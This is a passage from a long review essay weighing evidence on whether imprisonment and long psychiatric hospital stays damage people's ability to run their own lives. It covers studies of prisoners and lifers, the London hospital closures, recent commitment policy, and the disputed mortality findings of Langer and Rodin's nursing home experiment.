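A better measure of capacity would test what people can do. Meijers, Harte and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Self-Control after 3 Months of Imprisonment*, gave computerized tests to 130 men in their first week at a remand prison, which mostly holds people awaiting trial. They retested 37 of them after three months. Most of the others had gone home. The 37 included a larger share of violent offenders than the others but had done about as well on the first tests.

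The men did worse in two ways. In a gambling game, 29 of them bet an average of 61 percent of their available points, up from 51 percent. Their reaction times on a simple button-pressing task also became more uneven, which the researchers took as a sign of poorer attention. But they solved more puzzles that required planning several moves ahead, an average of 8.9 compared with 7.8 before. Their ability to stop themselves pressing a button when they heard a beep did not change significantly.

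Meijers and colleagues conclude that prison may reduce self-control. They had no control group, and they think practice explains the better planning. They also argue that practice should have improved the other results, so the real decline may be larger than the measured one. This is reasonable for reaction times but less convincing for the gambling game, where a higher bet is not necessarily a worse result. A man who remembers the game from three months earlier and knows the points are worth nothing may bet more because he feels confident.

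Even if the decline is real, loss of autonomy may not be the cause. The researchers blame an impoverished environment in which prisoners have little exercise, company or mental challenge, as well as few decisions to make. The men estimated that they spent six and a half hours of the daytime in bed. Stress and bad sleep could have similar effects, according to the researchers. The men had also been in prison nearly four times before on average, for a total of about eleven months, so the first test did not show what they were like before they were ever imprisoned.

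It is also unclear how much such scores matter outside prison. *Value preference in forensic population*, a 2025 review of how offenders choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, covers two long-term studies. One followed 213 men on parole for about fourteen months and found that impatience at the start did not predict later crime or drug use. The other followed 411 males to the age of 56 and found the opposite. The review also notes that someone who takes the immediate reward may be unable to resist it, or may just not care to weigh the options. Prisoners could stop caring to weigh the options without losing the ability to do so.

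Comparing prisoners with people outside is even less informative about what prison does. *Rewriting the crime divide* reports that Colombian prisoners, both violent and non-violent, did worse than a comparison group on tests of working memory, but the difference may have existed before their arrest.

### Young offenders followed for seven years

Adolescents are a good group to study because they are still learning to manage themselves. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* (Chen, Chiciu and Geleto, 2026) used interviews with 1,336 young people from Philadelphia and Phoenix whom courts had found guilty of serious offenses. On average, they spent a quarter of the follow-up period in jails, prisons or detention centers.

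Immature people are more likely to be locked up, so prisoners will seem immature even if prison has no effect on them. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each person with himself. When someone had been locked up for more of a year than was usual for him, they checked whether he was less mature at the end of that year than his own history would predict. They also tested whether a dip in maturity led to more time locked up the following year.

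Confinement went with slightly slower gains in maturity, and lower maturity went with slightly more confinement later. A young person could therefore get caught in a loop, in which acting on impulse puts him in jail and jail slows his progress in controlling his impulses. Comparing each person with himself over time rules out fixed differences between people, such as childhood poverty, but not changes that happen at the same time. Starting to use drugs, for example, could make a boy more impulsive and also get him arrested.

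Chen and colleagues split maturity into temperance (controlling impulses and aggression), perspective (thinking about the future and other people), and responsibility (self-reliance and resisting pressure from friends). The link between confinement and maturity came mainly from temperance. Responsibility is the closest to self-direction, so this is weak evidence that confinement had little effect on self-direction. The researchers had expected this because they thought a detention center gives young people few chances to practice making decisions but does not reduce the self-reliance they already have.

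The temperance scores came from responses to statements such as "People who get me angry better watch out". In a prison like the one in Tennessee, that could be a sensible way to behave. Some of what looks like slower development may be young men accurately describing how they have to act in prison.

Earlier work on the same young people suggests that the harm passes. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Dmitrieva and others, which found that time in institutions was associated with smaller short-term gains in maturity, including responsibility. Over the full seven years, however, total time locked up was unrelated to how much they had matured. In contrast, Thomas and others followed a different group of detained youths for sixteen years and found that longer confinement and harsher facilities were associated with worse psychosocial outcomes in adulthood, after accounting for mental health,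 poverty and the seriousness of the offense. The findings may differ because Thomas's group was older by the end, or because the researchers defined maturity differently.

### Men serving very long sentences

If prison slowly destroys people's ability to direct their lives, the damage should be clearest in people who went in young and stayed for decades. The men Hulley and colleagues surveyed were about twenty-one on average when sentenced, and all had to serve at least fifteen years before they could be considered for release. The researchers also interviewed 126 prisoners.

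Each man rated how often he had each problem and how hard it was to deal with, both from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a severity score of up to 25, and gave a 0 to any problem he never had. These are average scores for men at different points in their minimum terms.

| | First sixth | Up to one-third | Middle third | Last third | Past minimum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
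| Men in the group | 58 | 100 | 86 | 27 | 20 |
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Following other people's rules and orders | 16.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Feeling that you have no control over your life | 12.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Being bored | 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Worries about release | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Problems with mental well-being | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

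Most problems seem to get milder. Two earlier and much smaller surveys had also compared prisoners at different stages and found that the worst problems were much the same at each. The earlier researchers concluded that the problems of a long sentence do not build up over time, because prisoners learn to cope. Hulley and colleagues agree that prisoners cope, but argue that coping changes them. A man who trains himself not to get attached to anyone will stop missing people and score lower on the survey, but he will also be a worse husband or father when he gets out.

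Their interviews support this. One man said that prison makes you harder, colder and more detached. Another said his friends had told him on a visit that he was just existing. A third no longer felt safe or had feelings for people, and when the interviewer asked whether that came from the offense or the sentence, he said the sentence.

Hulley and colleagues describe distrust, emotional distance and withdrawal from other people, and they specifically say they are not claiming that these men had become psychologically dependent on the prison. The damage they describe is serious, but a cold and suspicious man may still be able to find a flat, and may be more determined than most to run his own life.

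The scores for control may have fallen because the men found ways to control more of their day, stopped caring about control, or were given more of it. The last is possible because the researchers included open prisons, where prisoners usually have more freedom, to reach men near the end of their sentences. The differences between groups on the two questions about rules and control were also small enough to be due to chance.

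The groups also differed in other ways. Compared with men past their minimum term, those at the very beginning of their sentences were eight times as likely to have a minimum of twenty years or more and about fifteen times as likely to deny their guilt. Both would make people angrier. The survey also missed the people who had coped worst. Of just over 1,000 men and women who met the criteria for the wider study, about 200, nearly one in five, had moved to a secure hospital under the Mental Health Act during their sentence. A study done inside prisons will make long sentences look safer than they are if it leaves these people out.

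### Released lifers

Marieke Liem and Maarten Kunst (2013) interviewed 25 people in the United States who had been released from life sentences. According to Hulley and colleagues, Liem and Kunst found symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, along with others that are not part of that disorder. The former prisoners distrusted people, had difficulty with relationships and decisions, became disoriented in public places, and felt that they did not belong in the present.

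Liem and Kunst called this post-incarceration syndrome. GBH's *Why people leave prison more broken than when they entered* (2023) traces the term to the addiction specialist Terence Gorski, who used it in 2001 for a combination of post-traumatic stress, institutionalization, antisocial traits, sensory deprivation and substance use. The American Psychiatric Association does not recognize it. Its weakness, like that of Barton's institutional neurosis, is that it groups problems with different likely causes under one name. A fight could cause the post-traumatic stress and years of following a timetable could cause the trouble with decisions, so a man might easily have one without the other.

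In The Fray describes a wrongly convicted man named Bermudez who, after his release, got lost a few blocks from his home. He was forty and had lived in the town for months. He would not stop a car because he thought someone might call the police, and he was afraid to ask a store clerk because it would seem odd that he was wandering around. After half an hour he was panicking, and he eventually phoned his wife, who talked him home. Bermudez had thought of the obvious solutions but rejected them because he expected people to treat him as a criminal, which had already happened to him once, though to a visitor he would have looked like a man who could not find his way around.

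In *After life imprisonment*, Liem reports on interviews with more than sixty people who had served long sentences for homicide, and describes the same cluster of symptoms. Leiden University's *Life after a life sentence* (2016) summarizes her view that many no longer feel part of daily life because they have missed the usual stages of adulthood. She recommends giving lifers some control over their own lives before release.

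That seems sensible, but her interviewees often still lacked full control over their lives after release. Lifers usually leave prison on parole, and a parole officer can restrict where they live, whom they see and how far they travel. Someone who hesitates over decisions may be out of practice, or may know that a wrong decision could send him back to prison for life.

### "Deep freeze" or lasting damage?

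The follow-up studies mostly found that prisoners kept the same abilities and became less unhappy, but the released lifers who were interviewed had serious problems that had lasted for years. Hulley and colleagues call the more hopeful interpretation "deep freeze". On that view, a prisoner adapts on the surface while his real self is preserved, and it thaws when he gets out.

Part of the disagreement comes from who was studied. Zamble and Porporino interviewed a general group of prisoners, while Liem looked for people who had killed someone and then spent much of their lives in prison. Both could be right if most prisoners come through largely intact but a minority with very long sentences do not. Haney's view that severe dependence is rare but real would then also be correct.

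The researchers also differed in when they looked and what they looked for. A study that ends while a man is still in prison cannot show whether he can manage outside. He may not have had to budget or choose a doctor for ten years, so neither he nor the interviewer would notice if he no longer could. The problem would become clear after release, but most of the follow-up studies ended before then. Lifers talking about their release are describing the period when dependence should appear.

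But the interviews include no measurements from before prison and no comparison with similar people who were not imprisoned. Someone who has killed a person may have nightmares and avoid company whether or not he goes to prison. A man who grew up with violence may never have trusted anyone. People who volunteer to talk about life after prison may also have had unusually bad experiences. *I Wouldnt Change Who Ive Become*, a study of people sentenced to life as juveniles, notes that earlier interview research on released lifers focused on hardship and reoffending.

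Interviews can also give the opposite result. Maier and Ricciardelli (2021), in *Prison didn't change me, I have changed*, talked to more than fifty former prisoners in Ontario, who said they had become calmer, stronger and more patient in prison. Researchers who accept lifers' reports that prison damaged them need a reason to reject these reports of improvement. Both groups may describe themselves accurately, but people are poor judges of what changed them over ten or twenty years, and they would have grown older outside prison as well. Nearly all of this evidence is about men. Crewe, Hulley and Wright (2017), in *The Gendered Pains of Life Imprisonment*, point out that most research on the effects of prison pays little attention to women.

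Most prisoners do not seem to become unable to direct their own lives after several years without control over them. There is stronger evidence that long imprisonment makes people distrustful and emotionally distant than that it leaves them unable to make decisions, and violence in prison could explain much of the distrust. Goodstein's study is the main reason to think that fitting in well in prison may make life harder after release, but it needs to be repeated, controlling for how many friends and job prospects prisoners had outside.

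Judges differ in severity, so one man sometimes goes to prison while another gets probation for nearly the same offense and record. Researchers could run a much better test by giving both men practical tasks before sentencing, such as planning a budget, comparing two jobs or sorting out a mistaken bill, and testing them again a year after the prisoner's release. If the former prisoner had fallen behind, researchers would still need to find out whether he had forgotten how to do these things or had missed the chance to learn them while the other man did.

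## What changed when long-stay patients left the hospital?

Hospital closures offered a way to test whether the wards had disabled their patients. If a ward had made a patient apathetic and the damage could be undone, she should have become livelier after moving elsewhere. Closures are a fairer test than ordinary discharges because every patient has to leave, including those whom doctors would not have picked as seeming most able to cope.

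Improvement after discharge is stronger evidence about the hospital's effects than a lack of improvement. If a patient is just as withdrawn five years after leaving, he may have an illness that the hospital never affected, twenty years on a ward may have changed him permanently, or his new home may be much like the ward.

Chow and Priebe give several reasons why the hospitals closed. New antipsychotic drugs and community services made it possible to treat more people outside hospitals, and the civil rights movement demanded that patients be treated in the least restrictive place possible. Hospitals had also become a heavy expense for governments, and critics such as Goffman and Barton had made them harder to defend. These motives could lead to different kinds of closure, because a government that mainly wants to save money has little reason to pay for new homes for patients.

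### The closure of Friern and Claybury

The fullest evidence comes from Friern and Claybury, two large hospitals in north London. In 1985 the health authorities funded the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) to find out what happened to patients as the hospitals closed. *The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) summarizes thirteen years of the team's work. The team studied all the patients without dementia who had been at Friern for more than a year, and some of those at Claybury. There were 770 such patients in 1985, and nearly 400 more reached a one-year stay during the research.

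Between 1985 and 1993 the hospitals discharged 670 of these patients. *Outcome of long stay psychiatric patients resettled in the community* (Trieman, Leff and Glover, 1999) reports that the patients went to more than 140 residences. Nearly 80 percent moved into staffed houses, shared by an average of eight people. A sum of money known as a "dowry" went with individual patients to help pay for their care.

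The team assessed patients in the hospital and again one and five years after they left. For the first year, *Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions* compares 494 patients who had left with 279 similar patients who seemed likely to stay for another year. The five-year results compare patients only with their own earlier records.

By the five-year visit, 126 of the 670 patients had died, no more than the researchers would have expected if the patients had stayed in hospital. Leff and Trieman (2000) obtained data on 523 of the survivors in *Long-stay patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals*. *Factors Associated with Length of Stay in Psychiatric Inpatient Services in London* reports a follow-up rate of only 53 percent. The two figures may measure different things, since many patients were unwilling to complete every interview.

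| | Five years after leaving |
|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms | No change overall |
| Problems of social behavior | No change overall |
| Using public transport and other local facilities | Better |
| Domestic skills | Better after one year, but some of the gain later disappeared |
| Number of people the patient knew | No change |
| Friends and people to confide in | More, though only a small proportion of patients benefited |
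| Rules and restrictions where the patient lived | 10 on average, compared with 26 on the wards |
| Wish to stay in the present home | 84% |
| Walking and continence | Steadily worse with age |

The average patient went from 26 restrictions to 10 and was no less ill. If strict rules had been keeping people deluded or withdrawn from day to day, relaxing them should have helped. After one year, the patients who left also did no better or worse on symptoms or behavior than the matched patients who stayed. This agrees with Johnstone's finding that people with schizophrenia had much the same negative symptoms inside and outside the hospital. The Friern comparison is better evidence than Johnstone's, because Friern eventually had to discharge nearly everyone.

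*Long-term outcome of long-stay psychiatric in-patients* (Trieman and Leff, 2002) reports that negative symptoms did not change on average across the 670 patients, but improved significantly in the earliest groups to leave. Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues had followed 114 of these early leavers for five years in *The TAPS Project. 22*. The hospitals discharged their most able patients first, so a livelier setting may have reduced withdrawal in people who were already less disabled. Wing and Brown had also found that better surroundings helped only some patients.

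The gain in skills is easier to explain. Patients on a ward had their meals cooked for them, and those who never left the grounds had no reason to learn the bus routes. In a house for eight people, someone has to wash up and go to the shops. Some patients may have recovered lost skills, while others could have done these things all along if allowed. Staff did the ratings, and they could see what a patient did more easily than what he was able to do. Either way, the hospital was responsible for much of the incapacity, even if it had not caused the illness.

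Some of that progress did not last. *Better off in the community?* (2010), a study of 87 long-stay patients, found that self-care and social functioning were better after one year but not after five. It recommended more training for staff in the houses. Old age could also explain part of the loss, since people with failing knees do less housework wherever they live.

### Thirty years in the hospital, one year out

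In *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital*, Thornicroft, Bebbington and Leff (2005) examined whether discharge reverses what Wing called institutionalism. They followed 73 patients from Cane Hill, a south London hospital that was closing. The patients had lived there for about thirty years on average, and nearly all had schizophrenia. Thirteen died of natural causes before the follow-up. The researchers compared the other 60 with 131 patients still at Friern and Claybury, matched for age, sex and how disturbed their behavior was.

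A year later the two groups had similar symptoms and behaviour, except that the leavers were less likely to act on bizarre ideas. Both groups had gained some friends. The researchers had expected the leavers to do better and wrote that their optimism had been misplaced.

Only one of the Cane Hill patients went to live independently. The others went to staffed accommodation, nursing homes or board-and-care homes. The researchers scored how restrictive each place was. The new homes were much less restrictive than the hospital in their rooms and services, but the scores for activities, personal possessions, meals, and health and hygiene did not improve significantly. Wing and Brown's patients had improved most when they spent less time doing nothing. If the Cane Hill patients had no more freedom to do things after the move than before, their unchanged symptoms are weak evidence against Wing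 and Brown.

Of the 40 patients who gave their views, at least 85 percent preferred the new home to the hospital. Forty percent had noticed changes for the better in themselves, and 4 percent changes for the worse.

In interviews at Cane Hill before the move, only a third of the patients wanted to stay in the hospital. Afterward, almost two-thirds wanted to stay in their new homes permanently. This change makes it less likely that they were simply resigned to wherever they lived, which was a possibility because long-stay patients often became reluctant to leave the ward. The 40 who answered were probably among the less disabled, though, so the others may have felt differently.

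Closing the hospitals seems to have ended a way of life that many patients disliked without removing whatever had made them ill. A person who was miserable in a crowded ward with 26 rules can feel better on the day he leaves, and that is a real benefit even if his symptoms don't change.

Patients mostly gained more choice and autonomy in everyday activities, which Thornicroft and his colleagues credit to the new homes. Their control over the direction of their lives changed much less. The authorities decided to close the hospital, so a patient like Samuel, who wanted to keep living in his, could not have stayed. Planners and staff also had a large say in which house each patient moved to. The London studies therefore cannot show what happens when people who have spent decades in an institution get real control over where and how they live.

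### Freedom, better housing or better preparation?

Patients who left the hospital usually got a smaller home, a more pleasant room and different staff as well as more freedom. Any of these could explain why they were happier.

Extra money probably does not explain the changes in London. Leff and colleagues found little overall difference in cost between care in hospital and care outside. The new staff were not highly trained either, since just over half of the 502 surveyed in the staffed homes had no formal qualification. But people may live better in a house for eight than on a large ward, even when the same money is spent.

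When Friern Hospital closed in 1993, 72 patients whom staff considered too disturbed for ordinary houses went to four special units. Trieman and Leff report that patients went to the unit serving their home area, whatever their clinical condition. This allows a rough comparison of different settings. One unit was a hostel that gave patients as much freedom as the ordinary staffed houses, while another had more restrictions than the average ward at Friern. A third offered very little active rehabilitation.

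Almost nothing changed in the first year. Over the next four years, the number of serious behavior problems fell by half, and the share of patients who were physically aggressive dropped from 47 percent to 7 percent. Twenty-nine of the 72 patients eventually moved to ordinary homes. The proportion who moved did not differ significantly between the units, so there was no sign that patients in the freest unit recovered faster. But each unit had only a dozen to about two dozen places, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. The unit with little rehabilitation also held a group of especially withdrawn patients, so the four groups may have been less alike than the method of placing them suggests.

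Over five years, these patients became better at looking after themselves, but their negative symptoms, such as apathy, got worse. The average score for domestic skills rose from 10.4 to 13.6, and scores for self-care, social skills and getting about the neighborhood also rose. The negative symptom score went from 1.1 to 1.8. Those who moved to ordinary homes had more skills and fewer behavior problems than those who stayed behind, but the same level of symptoms. Accounts of institutionalization usually group apathy with the loss of everyday skills, but these opposite changes suggest that the two have at least partly different causes. The delay also suggests that the Cane Hill researchers may have checked for changes too soon.

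*Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital* (Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues, 2005), a study from Como, Italy, followed 149 residents assigned to either six months of intensive rehabilitation before discharge or the usual routine. Raters who did not know which group each patient was in found the rehabilitation group less impaired and less disabled throughout the next five years. Both groups had left the hospital, so leaving cannot explain the difference.

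The longest follow-up had similar results. In the mid-1950s, Vermont's state hospital began a rehabilitation program for patients from its back wards. On average, they had been ill for sixteen years and in the hospital continuously for six. The program prepared them for jobs and housing and continued to help them after they left. Courtenay Harding and colleagues (1987) traced nearly all of the 269 patients about three decades later and judged that between half and two-thirds had recovered or improved considerably, a far better result than doctors at the time expected for chronic patients.

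DeSisto, Harding and colleagues (1995) then compared the Vermont patients with 269 patients from a state hospital in Maine, matched for age, sex, diagnosis and length of hospital stay. The Maine patients had received more traditional care. More than thirty years later, the Vermont patients were more likely to be working or otherwise productive, had fewer symptoms, and managed better in their communities.

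The researchers thought the Vermont patients did better because they had an earlier chance to adapt to life outside. That is plausible, but patients were not randomly assigned to Vermont or Maine, and the states may have differed in their job markets or in how welcoming small towns were. Vermont's staff also chose people for a rehabilitation program, and may have seen promise in them that case records do not show. Even if the program did cause the difference, it combined more freedom with work, housing and continued support, so the comparison is a poor guide to the effect of freedom alone.

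*Do long-term hospitalised patients benefit from discharge into the community?* (Priebe, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2002) compared 65 resettled patients in Berlin with 63 who had not been discharged. Quality of life improved among those who left, but they were also younger and had spent less time in psychiatric hospitals, so they may have had better prospects anyway. *Long-Term Patients in Supported Housing after Deinstitutionalisation* (2001) continued the research over a longer period and tentatively concluded, because the samples were small, that having more staff had no clear effect by itself. If that is right, better staffing alone does not explain the gains, although what staff do with their time might.

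Reviews of many closures broadly agree. Kunitoh's 2013 review of discharged long-stay patients found that their social functioning and quality of life usually improved or held steady, and their symptoms seldom got worse. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services* covers eighteen closure studies from seven countries. Most patients remained clinically stable, and some studies found improvement in positive symptoms. Only one of the eighteen assigned patients at random, and the studies were generally of low quality. *Mental health supported accommodation services* rated just five of 35 papers on such patients as high quality. There is therefore good reason to believe that planned closure did most patients no clinical harm, but much less reason to attribute these outcomes to any particular feature of their new lives.

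*A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Rubenstein, Glasby and colleagues, 2026) covers people without schizophrenia who left long-stay hospitals in the United Kingdom, namely people with intellectual disabilities and autistic people. Their lives generally improved after they left, but some of the gains soon leveled off and rarely brought them up to the level of similar people elsewhere. Psychosis is therefore not the only reason gains stop early. The long hospital stay may have done lasting damage, or hospitals may have held the people with the greatest needs.

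Loneliness outside the hospital also depended partly on the neighbors. TAPS surveyed the residents of two streets before patients from another London hospital, Tooting Bec, moved into a staffed home in each. It then ran an education campaign about mental illness in only one of the streets. Some residents there later visited the patients and invited them in, and the patients' social networks grew. Nothing like this happened in the other street. The experiment involved only one home in each street, but it suggests that patients' withdrawal does not fully explain their isolation after discharge.

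### Did closure send patients to the streets and prisons?

Very few of the London patients became homeless or were incarcerated, the outcomes that critics often attribute to deinstitutionalization. Leff and colleagues estimate that four of the 670 became homeless within five years, and three of those four had been homeless before they entered the hospital. None had disappeared from a staffed home.

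Eighteen patients committed 24 recorded offenses in the same period. Fifteen of the offenses were assaults. Nine of these were on members of the public, including an attempted murder and three sexual assaults. Three of the attackers went to prison and four to secure units. Thirteen patients, or 2 percent of the sample, committed all the assaults.

Far more patients returned to the hospital than became homeless or went to prison, so counting only those two outcomes would make closure look more successful than it was. Thirty-eight percent of the patients were readmitted during the five years, and a third of these stayed for over a year. On any given day, about one in ten of the patients who had left still needed a hospital bed, and planners had not allowed for this.

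Winkler and colleagues (2016), in *Deinstitutionalised patients, homelessness and imprisonment*, looked for every study that had followed long-stay patients after a hospital closure. They found 23 groups that researchers had checked for homelessness or imprisonment. Cases were sporadic, and most studies reported none. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because patients who drop out of a study are more likely to be on the street and researchers are more likely to study a well-organized closure than a chaotic one.

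The opposing argument rests mostly on national statistics. In 1939 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose compared eighteen European countries and found that those with more people in mental hospitals had fewer in prison. Penrose's hypothesis, as researchers now call it, is that when one kind of institution shrinks, the other tends to grow. The United States seems to fit it well, since its mental hospitals emptied and its prisons filled in the second half of the twentieth century.

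The two trends could have had separate causes. Longer sentences and the prosecution of drug offenses would have filled American prisons even if no hospital had closed. The populations also differed, since many asylum patients were women or elderly, while most prisoners are fairly young men. The economists Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll (2013) estimated that deinstitutionalization accounted for between 4 and 7 percent of the growth in American incarceration from 1980 to 2000. Because that growth was so large, even this small share amounts to tens of thousands of people.

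Winkler's result and Raphael and Stoll's can both be right, because they concern different people. Winkler's review followed people who were living in hospitals, many of whom moved to homes arranged for them. A man who developed schizophrenia at twenty in 1990 might have entered an asylum and stayed if he had fallen ill fifty years earlier. Instead, he would probably have spent a few weeks on an acute ward, gone back to his parents or a rented room, and returned to the ward when he got worse. If he lost the room and slept in a park, no study of discharged long-stay patients would count him.

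When Friern Hospital in London closed, planners cut the number of beds for short admissions, but had to reverse the decision because the service quickly ran into a crisis. Psychiatrists on night duty increasingly could not find beds for people who needed admission, and nurses thought patients were going home too early. Leff and colleagues called care for short admissions the one part of the replacement services with serious problems, though they could not say how much was due to the closure and how much to rising demand.

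Some younger patients still spend years in hospital, though not continuously. *Delayed discharges in an urban in-patient mental health service in England* describes people who go through repeated long stays with fairly short periods outside between them. They get neither a settled home nor the gardens, workshops and long friendships that the better asylums could offer. London patients who had used Friern's admission wards preferred those wards to the noisy general hospital units that replaced them, mainly because the grounds gave them space and freedom.

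*Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad* notes that findings on homelessness, prison and suicide conflict between countries, and links the bad outcomes to poorly organized care outside the hospital. This seems to be the best explanation. Closing a hospital does not make its residents homeless if they have somewhere to go, but later patients who might have lived there will also need somewhere to live.

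### From one institution to another

Some patients left one closed institution for another, such as a nursing home, a prison, or a forensic hospital (a secure hospital for people who have committed offenses). Researchers call this transinstitutionalization, a term that implies the same kinds of people now live in different buildings. Chow and Priebe report that the number of ordinary psychiatric beds kept falling in most Western countries, while the number of forensic beds and supported housing places rose in several. Some writers call this reinstitutionalization because they see institutional care growing again.

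Financial incentives encouraged some of these moves. After 1965, Medicaid, the American health program for the poor, shared nursing home costs with the states but did not cover care for most working-age adults in mental hospitals. A state could therefore save money by moving a patient from a mental hospital to a nursing home, whether or not the patient's life improved.

Planned closures also moved patients into nursing homes. *A study of long-stay patients resettled in the community* (2004) covers the 337 patients of Antonini, a mental hospital near Milan. About a third (110) went to nursing homes. Many may have been old and frail enough to need one, as some Cane Hill patients were. Twenty-two percent of the patients from Cane Hill moved to nursing homes.

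A residence's name or location is a poor guide to how much control its residents have. One of the four London units for difficult patients was a converted Victorian house on a pleasant street, but had about as many restrictions as the Friern wards. The hostel with no locked doors stood in the grounds of a psychiatric hospital. A nursing home might give a former patient her own room and a key, or might decide when she gets up and goes to bed. Supported housing can also keep institutional habits.

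A rise in forensic beds and prisoners does not by itself prove transinstitutionalization, because it may reflect harsher sentencing or greater fear of crime. To prove it, researchers would have to show that people now in other institutions would once have lived in asylums. They can often show this for nursing homes by tracing patients who moved there from asylums. The evidence for prisons is mostly statistical, and Raphael and Stoll's estimate suggests that the effect is real but far smaller than the raw trends imply.

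### Moves back toward commitment

American policy has turned toward confining more people. On July 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*. It called for moving homeless people into long-term institutions through civil commitment, the legal process for holding someone in a hospital against their will. It directed the attorney general to try to overturn court rulings and end settlements that limit commitment. It also directed federal departments to stop supporting "housing first" programs, which give homeless people a home without first requiring them to accept treatment or stop using drugs.

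States write most commitment law, so the order could not commit anyone directly, and its effect depended more on grants. In November 2025 the federal housing department tried to limit how much of its main homelessness funding could go to permanent housing. States, cities and charities sued, and in December a federal judge temporarily blocked the change.

Some states had already begun to widen their own commitment laws. In 2025 New York made it easier to commit people whose mental illness leaves them unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. California has broadened its definition of "gravely disabled" to include some people with severe addictions. But the Constitution limits whom states can commit. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled for Kenneth Donaldson, whom a Florida hospital had held for nearly fifteen years. The Court decided that a state cannot simply confine a person who is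 not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of family or friends.

States also lack beds. Their mental hospitals have fewer than 40,000, less than a tenth of the number of patients in 1955, and people sent by the criminal courts occupy many of those beds. Without new hospitals, wider commitment laws would mostly produce short stays on crowded wards.

England and Wales have moved partly in the opposite direction. The Mental Health Act 2025 raises the threshold for detaining people and, once the relevant parts take effect, will stop hospitals from detaining people for treatment only because they are autistic or have a learning disability. The government expects the full reform to take about ten years because it depends on having enough staff and services outside hospitals.

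The best argument for long commitment is that other arrangements have repeatedly failed for some patients. *Homelessness and Severe Mental Illness* describes a 59-year-old woman with schizophrenia who arrived at a New York emergency department filthy and disheveled two days after leaving a state hospital. She had been hospitalized more than eighteen times before that stay. Staff had tried group homes, single rooms, and both supported and independent apartments, but she antagonized the other residents and urinated on the floor. Her doctors sent her back to a long-term ward. Outside the hospital, someone like her may be evicted from one home after another.

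Few people sleeping on American streets have had that many chances at housing. *Putting mental health deinstitutionalisation back on track* includes a trial by Gulcur and colleagues (2003) of 225 people with serious mental illness in New York. Most came from the streets, and 68 came from two state psychiatric hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned them either to housing first or to the usual programs, which required people to show they were ready before getting a permanent home. The housing first group spent less time homeless and less time in psychiatric hospitals. The trial is a reason to offer people a home before concluding that they need to be confined, though it does not show that housing would have worked for the woman in New York.

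## Does giving residents more choice improve their lives?

The London hospital closures changed too many things at once to show how much freedom itself had helped patients. A more direct test is to leave people where they are, keep their care roughly the same and change only how much they decide for themselves. Researchers have mostly tried this in nursing homes, where residents were old and often frail but usually had no psychosis. They have tried it much less in prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

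### A plant and a film night

The American psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many nursing home residents were in poor condition partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment". If so, the damage might be reversible. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes how they tested this at a home in Connecticut.

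The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. According to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, they could decide how to arrange their furniture. They could also choose a plant to look after and pick which night to watch a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. These residents got plants too, but the nurses watered them, and staff told each resident which night to see the film.

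Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents seemed to be doing much better. Nurses judged that 93 percent of those they rated had improved overall, compared with 21 percent on the second floor. When the researchers ran a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, ten people from the fourth floor entered and only one from the second.

The effect on happiness was smaller. According to World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These figures cover 45 people, about half of the residents in the study. Many of the others were presumably too ill or confused to take part, so the result applies best to the more able residents.

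A bigger weakness of the design is that chance decided which floor got which message, but not which residents lived on each floor. Hall, a critic of Langer's work, makes this a central complaint in *Hotels and houseplants*, arguing that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff. Langer and Rodin partly dealt with this by picking two floors with similar residents, but they could not rule out the effect of something that happened on only one floor during those weeks, such as the arrival of a popular nurse. Each floor's own nurses also did the ratings, and although they did not know what the researchers were testing, those on the second floor knew who was watering the plants.

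It is also unclear what made the difference. The fourth-floor residents got a speech about their abilities, a few choices and a small daily job. The job could have helped without the choices, because watering a plant gives someone a reason to get up and something to talk about even if she didn't choose the plant. The other group heard that staff would take care of things, which may have discouraged them. Their decline accounts for almost a third of the gap in happiness.

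A later experiment by Banziger and Roush was better designed to separate these possibilities. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, one group of residents heard a message about making their own decisions, another heard that staff were responsible for their happiness, and a third served as a control. But the first group also got bird feeders at their windows, and watching birds could cheer up a bored person who had no wish to make more decisions. The study also had only 40 residents, so it was poorly suited to detecting modest differences between the three groups.

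### Twenty deaths

When Langer and Rodin returned to the Connecticut home eighteen months later, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favorably. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. This difference made the experiment famous. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that Langer told a nursing home industry conference that residents tended to live longer if they were responsible for a plant.

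The original test of this difference contained an error. The researchers reported a z-score of 3.14, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. A published correction reduced it to 1.73, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, with a call for "a more cautious interpretation of the mortality findings". The psychologist Green (2014) calculated that a gap this large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the two groups had the same risk of dying. He also reanalyzed the deaths with a more common test and again found no significant difference.

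The correction got little attention. According to McKnight's, the psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. In August 2026, *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still cited Langer and Rodin's work as demonstrating the health benefits of giving residents more discretion.

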